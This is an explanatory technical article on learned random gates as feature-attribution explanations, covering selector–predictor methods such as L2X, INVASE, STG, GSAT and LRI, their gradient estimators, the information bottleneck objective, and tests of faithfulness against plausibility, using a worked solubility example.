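# Learned Random Gates on Inputs as Explanations, and How to Test Whether They Reflect the Model

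## What a learned gate is and what it is meant to explain

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction by scoring how much each feature of the input mattered to it. A feature may be a pixel, a word, a column in a table or an atom in a molecule. Many of these methods probe a model that has already been trained. With learned gates, by contrast, a random switch sits between each feature and the model during training, and training adjusts how often the switch is open. How often it is open at the end of training serves as the feature's score.

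*Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022) illustrates the aim with solubility. Molecules that contain a hydroxyl group (−OH, an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom) often dissolve in water. In a simplified version of this case, half the molecules in a dataset dissolve, and a molecule dissolves exactly when it has an −OH group. Half of the soluble molecules and half of the insoluble ones also contain a ring of carbon atoms. A good explanation of the prediction "soluble" would give the −OH group a high score and the ring a low one.

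The method uses two networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole molecule and outputs, for each group of atoms, the probability that its gate is open. A random draw with that probability then determines whether the gate lets its atoms through or blocks them. Some designs add noise to a feature instead of blocking it. The predictor receives only what the gates let through and outputs a label. The mask is the set of gate values for one molecule, or the probabilities behind them. In joint training, both networks learn together by minimizing the prediction error plus a penalty on gates that let too much through. A model like this one, which produces its mask as part of making the prediction, is called self-explainable. Post-hoc gating instead fits gates to a model whose weights are fixed.

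Early in training every gate is noisy. When the −OH gate happens to close, the predictor receives a soluble molecule that looks just like an insoluble one. The error jumps, so gradient descent pushes the gate towards open. When the ring's gate closes, the error doesn't change, because the ring has no connection with solubility. Nothing counteracts the penalty, so the gate stays noisy. Researchers call a feature label-irrelevant if noise can replace it without reducing accuracy. The reasoning is that if a predictor does as well with the ring scrambled as with it intact, it got nothing from the ring that it could not get elsewhere.

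The word "elsewhere" matters when two parts of the input carry the same information. Suppose every molecule with an −OH in the dataset also has a methyl group (a carbon with three hydrogens) at its other end, and no other molecule has one. The predictor can then infer solubility from either group. Adding noise to the −OH doesn't hurt the prediction as long as the methyl gate stays open, and vice versa, so the penalty favors keeping only one gate open. Which one stays open may depend on the random initialization, because the training objective doesn't include the chemical fact that the −OH is what makes the molecule dissolve.

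### Two measures of information

Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

with the sum running over all pairs of values. Since half the molecules dissolve, guessing the label blind is a fair coin toss, or one bit of uncertainty. Checking for an −OH group settles the matter, so the mutual information between −OH and solubility is 1 bit. Between the ring and solubility it is zero.

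The relevance of features cannot always be judged one at a time. *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) uses a synthetic test in which the label depends on the product of two inputs. Neither input alone carries information about the label, but the pair does. Redundancy causes the opposite problem. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* (2018) uses a stricter notion, strong relevance, which requires a feature to add information about the label beyond what all the other features supply together. The ring fails that test, as it should. But in the dataset with the methyl groups, the −OH and the methyl also fail, because each adds nothing once the other is known.

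The penalty on gates usually involves a second quantity. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a probability distribution P lies from a reference distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log₂ [ P(a) / Q(a) ].

The divergence is zero when P and Q are the same. For a gate, P gives the probabilities of being open or closed, and Q is the prior gate probability, a fixed reference towards which the penalty pulls every gate. If the prior is 0.5, a gate that is open 90 percent of the time has a divergence of 0.53 bits. The average divergence, summed over all gates, is an upper limit on how much information about the input can get through. The method is therefore a form of the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping information that predicts the label while limiting how much passes through from the input.

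### Where the design came from

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, brought the two-part design to text classification. They trained a "generator" (the selector) to pick a few words from a beer review and an "encoder" (the predictor) to recover the reviewer's rating from those words alone. L2X, the method of Chen and colleagues, extended the idea to other kinds of input and to existing models. Its selector picks a fixed number of features for each input, and its predictor learns to imitate the outputs of the model under study. Yoon et al. (2019), in *INVASE*, let the number of features vary between inputs and added a baseline network to help train the selector. *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* has no selector network. It learns one gate per feature for the entire dataset, so it selects columns of a table but does not explain individual rows.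 In 2022, Miao and colleagues put gates on the edges of graphs in their GSAT method, and Miao, Luo and colleagues put them on points in space, such as atoms or particle-detector hits, in the LRI method of *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*. The same year, *Explainability as statistical inference* recast L2X and two other methods as cases of one statistical model with a selector and a predictor. Such gates are still used, though not always as explanations. Naor and Lindenbaum (2025), in *Hybrid Autoencoders for Tabular Data*, train them to help reconstruct unlabelled table rows and treat them as a kind of data augmentation. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) uses them to find groups of related features without labels, and *GRAFT* (2026) shares one set of gates across all subjects in survival analysis. On graphs, *Combating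 Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) builds on GSAT, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) retrains it as the inherently interpretable baseline. *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (2026) uses a closely related method without the randomness, in which features of brain recordings are multiplied by learned weights between 0 and 1 that also enter into an importance score.

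### Three questions people bring to a mask

In the earlier dataset, −OH and methyl always occur together. Suppose the mask for one soluble molecule has the −OH gate open and every other gate noisy. A reader might conclude that the −OH carries information about solubility in the data, that the model used the −OH to reach its prediction, or that the model used the group a chemist would expect. These are different claims, and they need not all be true here. Both groups carry one bit about the label, but a particular model may have used only the methyl, while the chemist expects the −OH.

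Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, use real records to show that an explanation can reflect the data rather than the model. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, to explain a linear model that predicts five-year mortality for 25,535 people. The model's inputs were age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. The version of Shapley values that is true to the data tracks how the expected prediction changes once a feature's value is known. It gave body mass index credit because the index is correlated with the features the model does use. The version that is true to the model breaks the dependence between features, and it gave the index no credit. Chen and colleagues defend both versions, for different uses. For loan applicants who want to lower their predicted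 risk of default, the version true to the model worked much better. In simulated gene data, where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the label, the version true to the data recovered more of the 40. Specialists still disagree about which version should be the standard choice, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists some on each side.

Learned gates have the same problem. In joint training, the target is the label in the data, so the −OH and the methyl are equally good candidates, and the mask shows one feature that was enough to predict the label. L2X instead targets the output of the model under study, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. If that model uses only the methyl group, its output is also perfectly predictable from the −OH, and an L2X selector limited to one group could select either. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X implicitly trains a surrogate,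 a second model that reproduces the first one's predictions from the selected features. The features that work for the surrogate may not be the ones the original model relied on.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what people expect or know to be relevant. For the model that reads only the methyl, a mask on the −OH is plausible but unfaithful, and a chemist would think the faithful mask, on the methyl, was a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider the plausible but unfaithful case potentially the worst. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model made the prediction.

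They also conclude that human judgement, including human annotations, should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would need no explanation. This rule changes how to read some well-known results. In the beer reviews, about 96 percent of the words that Lei and colleagues' best selector chose for a beer's appearance fell in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance, against about 81 percent for an attention-based baseline. That is good evidence that the selections are plausible, but little evidence about whether the selected words drove the predicted rating.

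In practice, a method can do better on one of these properties and worse on the other. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared several ways of scoring words for the same movie-review classifier in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets with human-marked evidence. One of these methods, LIME, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Attention weights agreed better with the human marks than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect ranking). But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention.

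Deletion of this kind is one of two standard tests. For the molecule, let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted label on the full input x, and let r be the part of x that the explanation picks out.

- **Sufficiency:** the prediction holds when features outside the explanation change. DeYoung and colleagues compute m(x) − m(r), where a small difference is good.
- **Necessity:** the prediction changes when features in the explanation change. They compute m(x) − m(x without r), where a large difference is good, and language researchers call this comprehensiveness.

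Say the model gives 0.95 for "soluble" on the whole molecule, 0.93 on the −OH alone and 0.40 on the molecule without the −OH. The −OH is then sufficient, because keeping it alone lowers the score by only 0.02, and necessary, because removing it lowers the score by 0.55. If the model instead accepted either the −OH or the methyl as a sign of solubility, the −OH would still be sufficient, but removing it would barely change the score.

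A jointly trained system still needs such tests. The predictor receives only what the gates let through, so if the ring's gate was firmly shut, the predictor never received the ring. But the predictor may have ignored much of what it did receive, and a gate with a keep probability of 0.5 was open half the time. The selector also read the whole molecule, and its choice of which gates to open can itself reveal the label, a failure known as encoding. DeYoung and colleagues roughly accept the mask as showing what the predictor used when the model makes hard, all-or-nothing selections, on the assumption that the two networks are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg disagree, holding that inherent interpretability is a claim that needs proof like any other.

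Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several self-explainable models for graphs. One of them, GISST, uses penalised attention weights on edges and features instead of random gates. On 2,039 molecules labelled by whether they cross the blood–brain barrier, GISST was right 87 percent of the time. Cutting test molecules down to the explanation changed whether the prediction was correct in 29 percent of cases, compared with 21 percent for random pieces of the same size. Results varied widely over five runs (a standard deviation of 25 points for the explanations), so the explanations may not have been worse than random, but nothing suggests they were better. On a synthetic dataset where a planted pattern fixes the label, the explanations did better than random pieces, changing whether the prediction was correct in 14 percent of cases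 compared with 32 percent. The outcome therefore varied with the data, and high accuracy did not guarantee a sufficient explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions.

Some of the trouble may come from the masking itself. A molecule reduced to its −OH, or with the −OH removed, is unlike anything in an ordinary model's training data. Such a difference between training and test inputs is called distribution shift. Miao and colleagues raise it in the GSAT paper as an objection to post-hoc gating. They argue that a model trained on whole graphs may fail to use the information left in a masked graph, so its error is a poor guide to what the mask kept. A jointly trained predictor has been trained on masked molecules, but mostly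 with the masks its own selector tends to produce. If a tester closes the −OH gate by hand after the selector has learned to keep it open, the predictor gets a kind of input that was rare in its training, and a fall in its confidence may be due as much to the unusual input as to the missing −OH.

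## Choosing a gate and making it trainable

Gradient descent can push the −OH gate towards open only if a small change in the gate's keep probability makes a small change in the error. A plain on/off gate fails this condition. Suppose the keep probability p is 0.9. To sample the gate, a program draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and opens the gate if u is above 1 − p, here 0.1. A draw of u = 0.3 opens the gate, and still does if p rises to 0.91 and the threshold falls to 0.09, so the error doesn't change. The derivative of the error with respect to p is zero for every draw except one that lands on the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation, which finds gradients by multiplying derivatives from the error back to each parameter, therefore returns zero for p.

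The average error does depend on p. Say the error is 0.1 with the gate open and 2.0 with it closed. The average is then 0.1p + 2.0(1 − p), which has a slope of −1.9, so training pushes the gate strongly towards open. With few gates, the average can be computed exactly by running the predictor on every possible mask, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, recommend doing so wherever it is feasible. Five groups of atoms give 32 masks, but thirty give more than a billion. Larger problems therefore need an estimate of the slope from a few sampled masks. One method softens the gate so that its derivative no longer vanishes, and another keeps the gate hard and uses only the sampled errors.

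### Softened gates

The binary concrete gate, which Maddison and colleagues proposed and which others know as Gumbel-softmax, replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve:

z = sigmoid( [ log(p / (1 − p)) + log(u / (1 − u)) ] / T ).

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−a)), maps any number a to a value between 0 and 1, and T is the temperature. Backpropagation can pass through z to p because z is a smooth function of p and all the randomness comes from u, whose distribution is fixed. This is called the reparameterization trick.

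If p = 0.9, u = 0.3 and T = 0.5, the two logarithms are 2.20 and −0.85, which add up to 1.35. Dividing by 0.5 gives 2.70, whose sigmoid is about 0.94, so the gate is almost fully open. The same draw gives 0.79 at T = 1 and 0.999999 at T = 0.1. At any temperature, z is above one half exactly when u is above 0.1, so rounding z recovers the hard gate with its keep probability of 0.9.

A low temperature makes the gate nearly on/off, but it brings back the original problem of a derivative close to zero for most draws. The derivative of z with respect to log(p / (1 − p)) is z(1 − z) / T. For u = 0.3, it falls from 0.12 at T = 0.5 to 0.00001 at T = 0.1, while for a draw right at the threshold it rises from 0.5 to 2.5. The gradient becomes noisy because a few draws contribute a great deal and the rest almost nothing. At a high temperature, training fits the predictor to half-open gates, so the model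 can perform worse when hard gates replace them at test time. Maddison and colleagues found such a gap in their experiments. They describe the gradient as unbiased for the softened problem but biased for the on/off problem.

A concrete gate also poses a problem for explanations because it never quite reaches zero. Suppose the −OH feature is 1 for molecules that have the group and 0 for the rest, and the gate multiplies it by 0.02. The predictor receives either 0.02 or 0, and a network with large enough weights can recover the original value from that difference. The mask would then show a nearly closed gate even though the predictor could still make full use of the feature.

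L2X uses the version of the concrete variable that chooses among many options. The selector gives each feature a score. L2X adds independent random noise to the logarithm of each score and applies a softmax, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on one feature. L2X repeats the draw k times and keeps the largest weight that each feature received. The result is close to a mask with k ones (or fewer, if two draws land on the same feature). The user must fix k beforehand, which *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps, 2026) calls a key limitation. With k = 2, the explanation of a soluble molecule lists two groups even when the −OH alone determines the label, and the second group may be the ring.

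Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, wanted exact zeros for another reason, to prune weights from a network and save computation. Their hard concrete gate takes a concrete value s, stretches its range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1:

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The value of 0.94 from the worked case stretches to 1.02, which the clipping turns into exactly 1. Any s below about 0.083 becomes exactly 0. The probability that the gate is not zero has a closed form,

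P(z ≠ 0) = sigmoid( log(p / (1 − p)) − T log(0.1 / 1.1) ),

and the penalty on open gates can use it directly. For p = 0.9 and T = 0.5 it comes to 0.97. Such a gate is exactly 1 in 73 percent of draws, exactly 0 in 3 percent and somewhere between in the rest. (Louizos and colleagues themselves set T to 2/3.) The price is that a clipped draw sends no gradient back from the predictor, so only the draws in between teach the gate anything about the prediction error.

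The stochastic gate (STG) in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* keeps the clipping and drops the sigmoid:

z = max(0, min(1, μ + ε)), with ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Training adjusts μ and leaves σ alone. The gate is open, at least partly, when μ + ε is above zero, that is, when ε is above −μ. Dividing by σ turns ε into a standard normal variable, so

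P(z > 0) = 1 − Φ(−μ/σ) = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and the last step uses the symmetry of the bell curve. Training starts from μ = 0.5 with σ = 0.5, and Φ(1) is 0.84. That figure counts every gate that lets something through. At the start a gate is fully closed in 16 percent of draws, fully open in another 16 percent and partly open in the remaining 68 percent. The choice of σ = 0.5 makes the penalty's pull on μ about as strong as it can be at the starting point, which helps irrelevant features to leave early.

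The noise also lets a closed gate reopen during training. If a gate without noise reaches zero, the blocked feature no longer affects the error, so its gradient is zero and the gate stays shut. An STG gate with μ slightly below zero still opens on some draws, and if the feature reduces the error on those draws, μ rises again. In one linear-regression run with 60 samples, the gate of a relevant feature reopened after about 4,000 passes through the data.

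The argument for using normal noise instead of the logistic noise in the concrete formulas is that it makes selection more stable. The logistic distribution has heavier tails, so extreme draws are more common and the gradient is noisier. The STG paper tests this by training the same network with each kind of gate to tell handwritten 3s from 8s, with the penalty set to leave about six pixels. Over 20 random starts, the number of selected pixels had a variance of 3.8 with hard concrete gates and 1 with STG, at similar accuracy (91.7 and 92.4 percent). The paper shows which pixels each run chose only as overlaid images, where STG's choices agree more. Noisy selection does little harm when the aim is to shrink a network, because any sufficiently small set of weights will do, but it matters more when people read the selection as a finding. However, STG's own developers ran these tests, and stable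 selection doesn't rule out other inputs that would work equally well. If all 20 runs kept the methyl group, readers would not learn that the −OH could have served just as well.

### Noise on positions

When the features are positions in space, a method can shift them instead of blocking them. Miao and colleagues' LRI-Gaussian adds a random shift ε to the three coordinates of each point. The shift is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a 3 × 3 covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the shifts spread in each direction. The selector produces a separate Σ for every point.

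A usable covariance matrix must be positive definite, meaning that the shift has a positive variance in every direction. Nine unrestricted numbers from a network would often break this rule. The selector therefore outputs an unrestricted matrix U and two positive numbers, a₁ and a₂, and the program computes

Σ = a₁UUᵀ + a₂I,

where I is the identity matrix. Along a direction v of length 1, the variance is a₁|Uᵀv|² + a₂. The part with U cannot be negative and a₂ is positive, so the sum is always positive. If U has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, with a₁ = 0.9 and a₂ = 0.1, the variance is 1.0 along the first axis and 0.1 along the other two. The noise then moves the point mostly along one line.

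The usual way to sample from such a distribution factors Σ into a triangular matrix and its transpose (the Cholesky decomposition), which Miao and colleagues found numerically unstable. They build the shift from the same parts as Σ:

ε = √a₁ U s₁ + √a₂ s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are independent vectors of standard normal numbers. The covariance of this sum is a₁UUᵀ + a₂I, as required, and the formula is smooth in U, a₁ and a₂, so gradients pass through it. Unlike a concrete gate, the noise here is not a stand-in for an on/off switch, so there is no bias of that kind.

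The predictors in this work connect each point to its k nearest neighbours and pass information along the connections. If the noise moved a point but the old connections stayed, they would still reveal which points had been close together, and the noise would hide much less than it appears to. LRI-Gaussian therefore rebuilds the neighbour graph from the shifted positions. This raises the original obstacle again, because a connection is either there or not. LRI-Gaussian avoids it by giving each connection a weight between 0 and 1 that falls smoothly with distance, and multiplying the neighbour's contribution by that weight. Since weights below 1 reduce the effective number of neighbours, the method connects each point to about 1.5k others instead of k.

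LRI-Gaussian tests whether a point's location matters by shifting the point, such as an atom in a molecule, without removing it. Its companion method, LRI-Bernoulli, deletes points and their connections to test whether their existence matters. The better choice depends on the data. Miao and colleagues compared the highest-ranked points from each method with those that experts would expect, using the same backbone network (Point Transformer). In simulated particle collisions, 75 percent of the top 24 detector hits came from the decay in question under LRI-Gaussian, compared with 68 percent under LRI-Bernoulli. For proteins that bind a drug-like molecule, 63 percent of the top 20 amino acids lay in the binding site under LRI-Gaussian, compared with 73 percent under LRI-Bernoulli.

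### Keeping the gate hard

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, needs no derivative of the predictor with respect to the gate. It uses the identity

slope of the average error = average of [ error(z) × derivative of log P(z) ],

where P(z) is the probability of the sampled gate value. For one gate, the derivative of log P(z) with respect to p is 1/p if the gate is open and −1/(1 − p) if it is closed. With p = 0.9 and the errors from before, an open draw gives 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 and a closed draw gives −2.0 / 0.1 = −20. Nine tenths of 0.11 plus one tenth of −20 is −1.9, the correct slope. But nine draws in ten point the wrong way, towards closing the gate, and only the rare closed draw corrects them. With hundreds of gates opening and closing at once, the estimate gets much worse, and the STG paper notes that with few samples even its sign is unreliable.

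Subtracting a baseline from the error helps. The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the sampled mask, because the derivative of log P(z) averages to zero. At p = 0.9, the average error is 0.29. With that as the baseline, the open draw gives −0.21 and the closed draw gives −17.1. The average is still −1.9, but both draws now push the gate towards open.

INVASE trains its selector this way, using a reinforcement learning method called actor-critic. The selector is the actor and draws hard masks. The predictor is the critic, and its error on the masked input is compared with the error of the baseline network, which reads the whole input. Training makes a mask more likely if its error is close to the baseline's and less likely if its error is much higher. Ellinson and colleagues report that INVASE produces good results but is slow to train.

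REBAR, which the later selector–predictor method REAL-X adopted, uses a concrete gate to reduce the noise in the score-function estimate. For each hard draw, it also computes the error with a matching soft gate and subtracts that from the hard gate's error. The two errors tend to rise and fall together, so most of the noise cancels. Subtraction alone would bias the estimate, so REBAR adds the missing amount back using the reparameterization trick, which gives a much less noisy estimate of it. The result is unbiased for the on/off problem. However, each step needs several runs of the predictor, and Louizos and colleagues raise this objection to all such corrections.

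The simplest way to train a hard gate is the straight-through estimator. The predictor receives a hard 0 or 1, and backpropagation treats the gate as if it were its keep probability. Maddison and colleagues note that this performs well in practice, but that nobody has shown which loss, if any, its gradient reduces.

| Method | Bias for the on/off problem | Variance | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
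| Concrete | Yes, more at high temperature | Low, but grows as temperature falls | One predictor run |
| Hard concrete | Yes | Above STG in the STG paper's tests | One predictor run |
| STG | Yes | Below hard concrete in the same tests | One predictor run |
| Straight-through | Yes | Usually low | One predictor run |
| Score function | None | High | One predictor run, but many more steps |
| INVASE | None | Lower with a good baseline | One predictor run and one baseline run |
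| REBAR | None | Low | Several predictor runs |

The ranking of soft and hard methods depends on how many samples are drawn per training step. Maddison and colleagues trained networks with layers of on/off units to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. With one sample per step, a concrete network, which is the soft method, reached a test error (negative log-likelihood) of 58.5, against 61.4 for a score-function method with a learned baseline. With 50 samples, the concrete network reached 53.4, but a stronger score-function method did better at 51.8. The on/off units were inside the network, not on its inputs, so the result is only a rough guide for masks.

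### One mask for the dataset or one per input

STG's global mask is shared by every row, so it needs only one μ per feature. The survival model *GRAFT* also uses the same random draw for all patients in a training batch, so that each batch tests one feature set. After training, GRAFT turns off the noise and uses max(0, min(1, μ)) as the gate.

A per-input design replaces the number μ with the output of a selector. Naor and Lindenbaum sample z = max(0, min(1, 0.5 + μ(x) + ε)), where a network computes μ(x) from the row x and σ is again 0.5. When the network outputs zero for a gate, that gate is open 84 percent of the time, as it is at STG's usual starting point.

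Suppose the −OH group determines solubility in small molecules and a charged group determines it in large ones. A global mask has to leave both gates open for every molecule, so it cannot show which group mattered for a particular molecule. A per-input mask can show this, but it also allows encoding, which a global mask prevents because its pattern of open gates is the same for every molecule.

A selector that chooses columns separately for each input also has to learn more from the same data. In *ProtoGate*, Jiang, Margeloiu and colleagues (2024) study biomedical tables with far more columns than patients and find that simple models such as the lasso, a linear model with a sparsity penalty, can beat advanced per-patient methods. They suspect that those methods miss features that matter for every patient, so their selector works in two stages. A penalty on its first layer drives many weights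 to zero, and a column whose weights are all zero cannot affect which gates open for any patient. The later layers then set clipped Gaussian gates for each patient separately. By design, a column that the first layer ignores can still reach the predictor if its own gate is open.

### What replaces a blocked feature

A network with a fixed number of inputs needs some number in every position, even when the gate is closed. In general the predictor receives

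zx + (1 − z)x̂,

where x is the feature's true value and x̂ is the replacement value. LRI-Bernoulli avoids the question by deleting points, which works because its predictors accept any number of them. For tables, images and text there are four common choices.

- **Zero.** L2X, INVASE and REAL-X use this, and plain multiplication by a gate amounts to the same thing. It costs nothing, but zero may already have a meaning. If 0 stands for "no −OH", a closed gate tells the predictor that the group is absent, when it should only withhold the information.
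- **The feature's mean.** If half the molecules have an −OH, the mean is 0.5. No real molecule has that value, so the predictor can separate "hidden" from "absent". For the same reason, the input is unlike any real one.
- **A draw from the feature's own distribution.** The program copies the value from a randomly chosen molecule. Each value is realistic, but the combination may not be. In the dataset where −OH and methyl always occur together, half of these draws would produce a mismatch.
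- **A draw conditional on the kept features.** The program samples a value that is likely given everything the gates let through, so the whole input stays realistic. This requires a second model of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to build.

Ellinson and colleagues consider the conditional draw ideal because the predictor then cannot distinguish replaced values from real ones, whereas fixed values make encoding easy. In practice, they draw each feature independently because that is simple.

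The choice between conditional and independent draws also affects what a mask can reveal about a model. Suppose a model with fixed weights uses only the −OH, and the −OH gate is closed while the methyl gate stays open. A conditional draw always restores the −OH, because the methyl implies that it is present. The prediction does not change, so the −OH looks irrelevant even though it is the only feature the model uses. An independent draw gets the −OH wrong half the time, which changes the prediction and reveals the dependence, but it also gives the model molecules that never occur in the data.

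## Setting the objective so that noise stays on irrelevant features

Prediction error alone doesn't reward keeping noise on the ring. Training would leave the ring's gate where it started and would open the gate of any feature that helped prediction even slightly. The objective therefore also needs a penalty, and the information bottleneck is one way to derive it.

Miao and colleagues derive GSAT this way. Let G be the full graph (for a molecule, atoms joined by bonds), Y the label, and G_S the graph that remains after the gates have removed some edges. The aim is to make

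I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G)

as large as possible. The first term is the information about the label that survives the gates. The second is the information about the whole input that survives, and β sets its price. Nobody can compute either term directly, because both involve probabilities over every possible gated graph. GSAT replaces each with a bound that a program can compute.

### The two bounds

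The true probability of the label given a gated graph, P(Y | G_S), is unknown, but the predictor supplies an approximation, P_θ(Y | G_S). Substituting it gives

I(G_S; Y) = H(Y) + average of log P_θ(Y | G_S) + average of KL( P(Y | G_S) ‖ P_θ(Y | G_S) ),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the input, 1 bit in the solubility data. The KL term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound. Since H(Y) depends only on the data, raising the bound means lowering the average of −log P_θ(Y | G_S), which is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. If the loss is 0.2 bits, the gated molecules carry at least 0.8 bits about solubility. They may carry more that a weak predictor has failed to use.

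For the second term, let P_φ(G_S | G) be the distribution over gated graphs that the selector produces for the input G. Its average over all inputs, P(G_S), is out of reach, so GSAT puts a simple reference distribution Q in its place:

I(G_S; G) = average of KL( P_φ(G_S | G) ‖ Q(G_S) ) − KL( P(G_S) ‖ Q(G_S) ).

Dropping the subtracted term gives an upper bound, whatever Q is. GSAT's Q takes the nodes of a graph, removes all the edges, and joins each pair of nodes with probability r, the prior gate probability. The selector's gates are also independent of one another once G is known, so the divergence splits into one part per edge:

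KL(Bern(p) ‖ Bern(r)) = p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)),

where Bern(p) is an on/off variable that is on with probability p. The full training loss is then

cross-entropy + β × the sum of KL(Bern(p) ‖ Bern(r)) over all edges.

Two atoms without a bond never gain one in the gated graph, but Q joins them with probability r, so each such pair adds log(1/(1 − r)) to the bound. The objective omits this constant because it doesn't depend on any trainable parameter.

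### What the bounds cover

The constant does matter to anyone who interprets the penalty as an amount of information. A gate at p = r = 0.5 has zero divergence, yet it lets its feature through in half of all draws. For edges, adding the constant corrects for this. It is not enough for a feature with its own value, such as a table column that records whether a molecule has an −OH group, because an open gate also reveals that value. A valid upper bound would need a further term, p × log(1/q(x)), where q(x) is the probability of the value x under the reference distribution. If the column's two values are equally likely, this term adds half a bit for a gate at 0.5. The usual penalty omits the term, so on such data it measures how far the gates have moved from r and is not an upper bound on the information they let through.

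The bound on the label term is also limited because it applies to the whole gated input, including the pattern of gates. The loss therefore also rewards encoding the label in that pattern. For example, a selector could keep the ring's bonds in soluble molecules and cut them in insoluble ones. Ellinson and colleagues prove that a loss with a sparsity penalty and fixed replacement values can even favour such encoding over the intended selection.

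Miao and colleagues add a theorem about the exact objective. Suppose a subgraph G* determines the label through an invertible function, apart from noise that is independent of the graph. The theorem states that G* then maximizes the objective for any β between 0 and 1. The proof turns the maximization into minimizing

(1 − β) I(G; Y | G_S) + β I(G; G_S | Y).

The first part is label information missing from the gated graph, and the second is information in the gated graph that the label does not account for. Neither can be negative, and according to the proof, G* brings both to zero.

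This guarantee has limits. Different subgraphs can tie for the maximum. If −OH and methyl always occur together, either one alone gets the same score, although a feature that matches the label only 90 percent of the time scores lower than the −OH. An invertible function also requires one pattern per label, but a molecule that does not dissolve because it lacks an −OH has no pattern to find. And the second part reaches zero only if the label determines the subgraph exactly, which a noisy label does not. If 10 percent of the solubility labels are wrong, the −OH carries 0.53 bits about the label and 1 bit about the molecule. At β = 0.6 it scores 0.53 − 0.6 = −0.07, while a selector that passes nothing scores 0. GSAT's β is much smaller, so this failure is unlikely in practice. The theorem also applies to the exact information terms, while training uses the bounds.

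### One gate by hand

A small calculation shows how the loss separates relevant from irrelevant features. Hold the predictor and all the other gates fixed, and suppose that closing one gate raises the average prediction loss by D. With natural logarithms, the part of the loss that depends on this gate is

(1 − p)D + β KL(Bern(p) ‖ Bern(r)).

Its derivative with respect to p is −D + β[logit(p) − logit(r)], where logit(a) = log(a/(1 − a)). Setting this to zero gives

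p = sigmoid( logit(r) + D/β ).

Since the second derivative, β/(p(1 − p)), is always positive, this is the only minimum. With r = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a ring with D = 0 gets p = 0.50, a slightly useful group with D = 0.05 gets 0.62, and an −OH with D = 0.5 gets 0.99. With r = 0.7, the three values are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.997. The gate on an irrelevant feature ends at p = r, so when r = 0.7, a keep probability of 0.7 can mean that the feature is useless.

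The calculation is only an illustration. In real training, the predictor changes along with the gates, and a selector network cannot set each p freely because it uses the same weights for every molecule. Softened gates also make the average loss nonlinear in p.

The value of D also depends on the other gates. Suppose the predictor can use either the −OH or the methyl, so that closing one gate leaves the prediction loss unchanged and closing both raises it by L. If the methyl gate is open with probability q, closing the −OH gate raises the expected prediction loss by D = (1 − q)L. With L = 1, r = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the objective is lowest when one gate, which can be either, is at 0.99 and the other is at 0.52. With L = 0.5, both gates settle at 0.76. The same redundancy can produce one confident gate or two less certain ones, depending on how large L is relative to the penalty.

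### Points and positions

In their later work on point clouds, Miao and colleagues use the same objective with different noise. LRI-Bernoulli, which deletes points, minimizes the cross-entropy plus β times the sum of KL(Bern(p) ‖ Bern(α)) over the points, where α is their name for r. LRI-Gaussian, which shifts points by random amounts, replaces this penalty with

β × the sum of KL( N(0, Σ) ‖ N(0, σI) ),

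where N(0, Σ) is the normal distribution of a point's shifts. The reference noise has the same variance σ in every direction. Along a direction in which the learned noise has variance s, the penalty is

½ [ s/σ − 1 − log(s/σ) ].

This penalty is zero at s = σ and grows without limit as s approaches zero, so some noise always remains. But an on/off gate can open completely for a finite penalty of log(1/r), which is 0.69 when r = 0.5.

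Small shifts raise the average loss roughly in proportion to their variance. If the rise is c per unit of variance, the best variance is

s = σ / (1 + 2cσ/β).

With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the variance is 1 when c = 0, 0.5 when c = 0.05, and 0.09 when c = 0.5. The noise can therefore shrink in one direction and stay large in another. In simulated particle collisions, shifting a detector hit along the particle's path changes the prediction less than shifting it sideways, so more noise remains along the path.

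### Information, counts and fixed sizes

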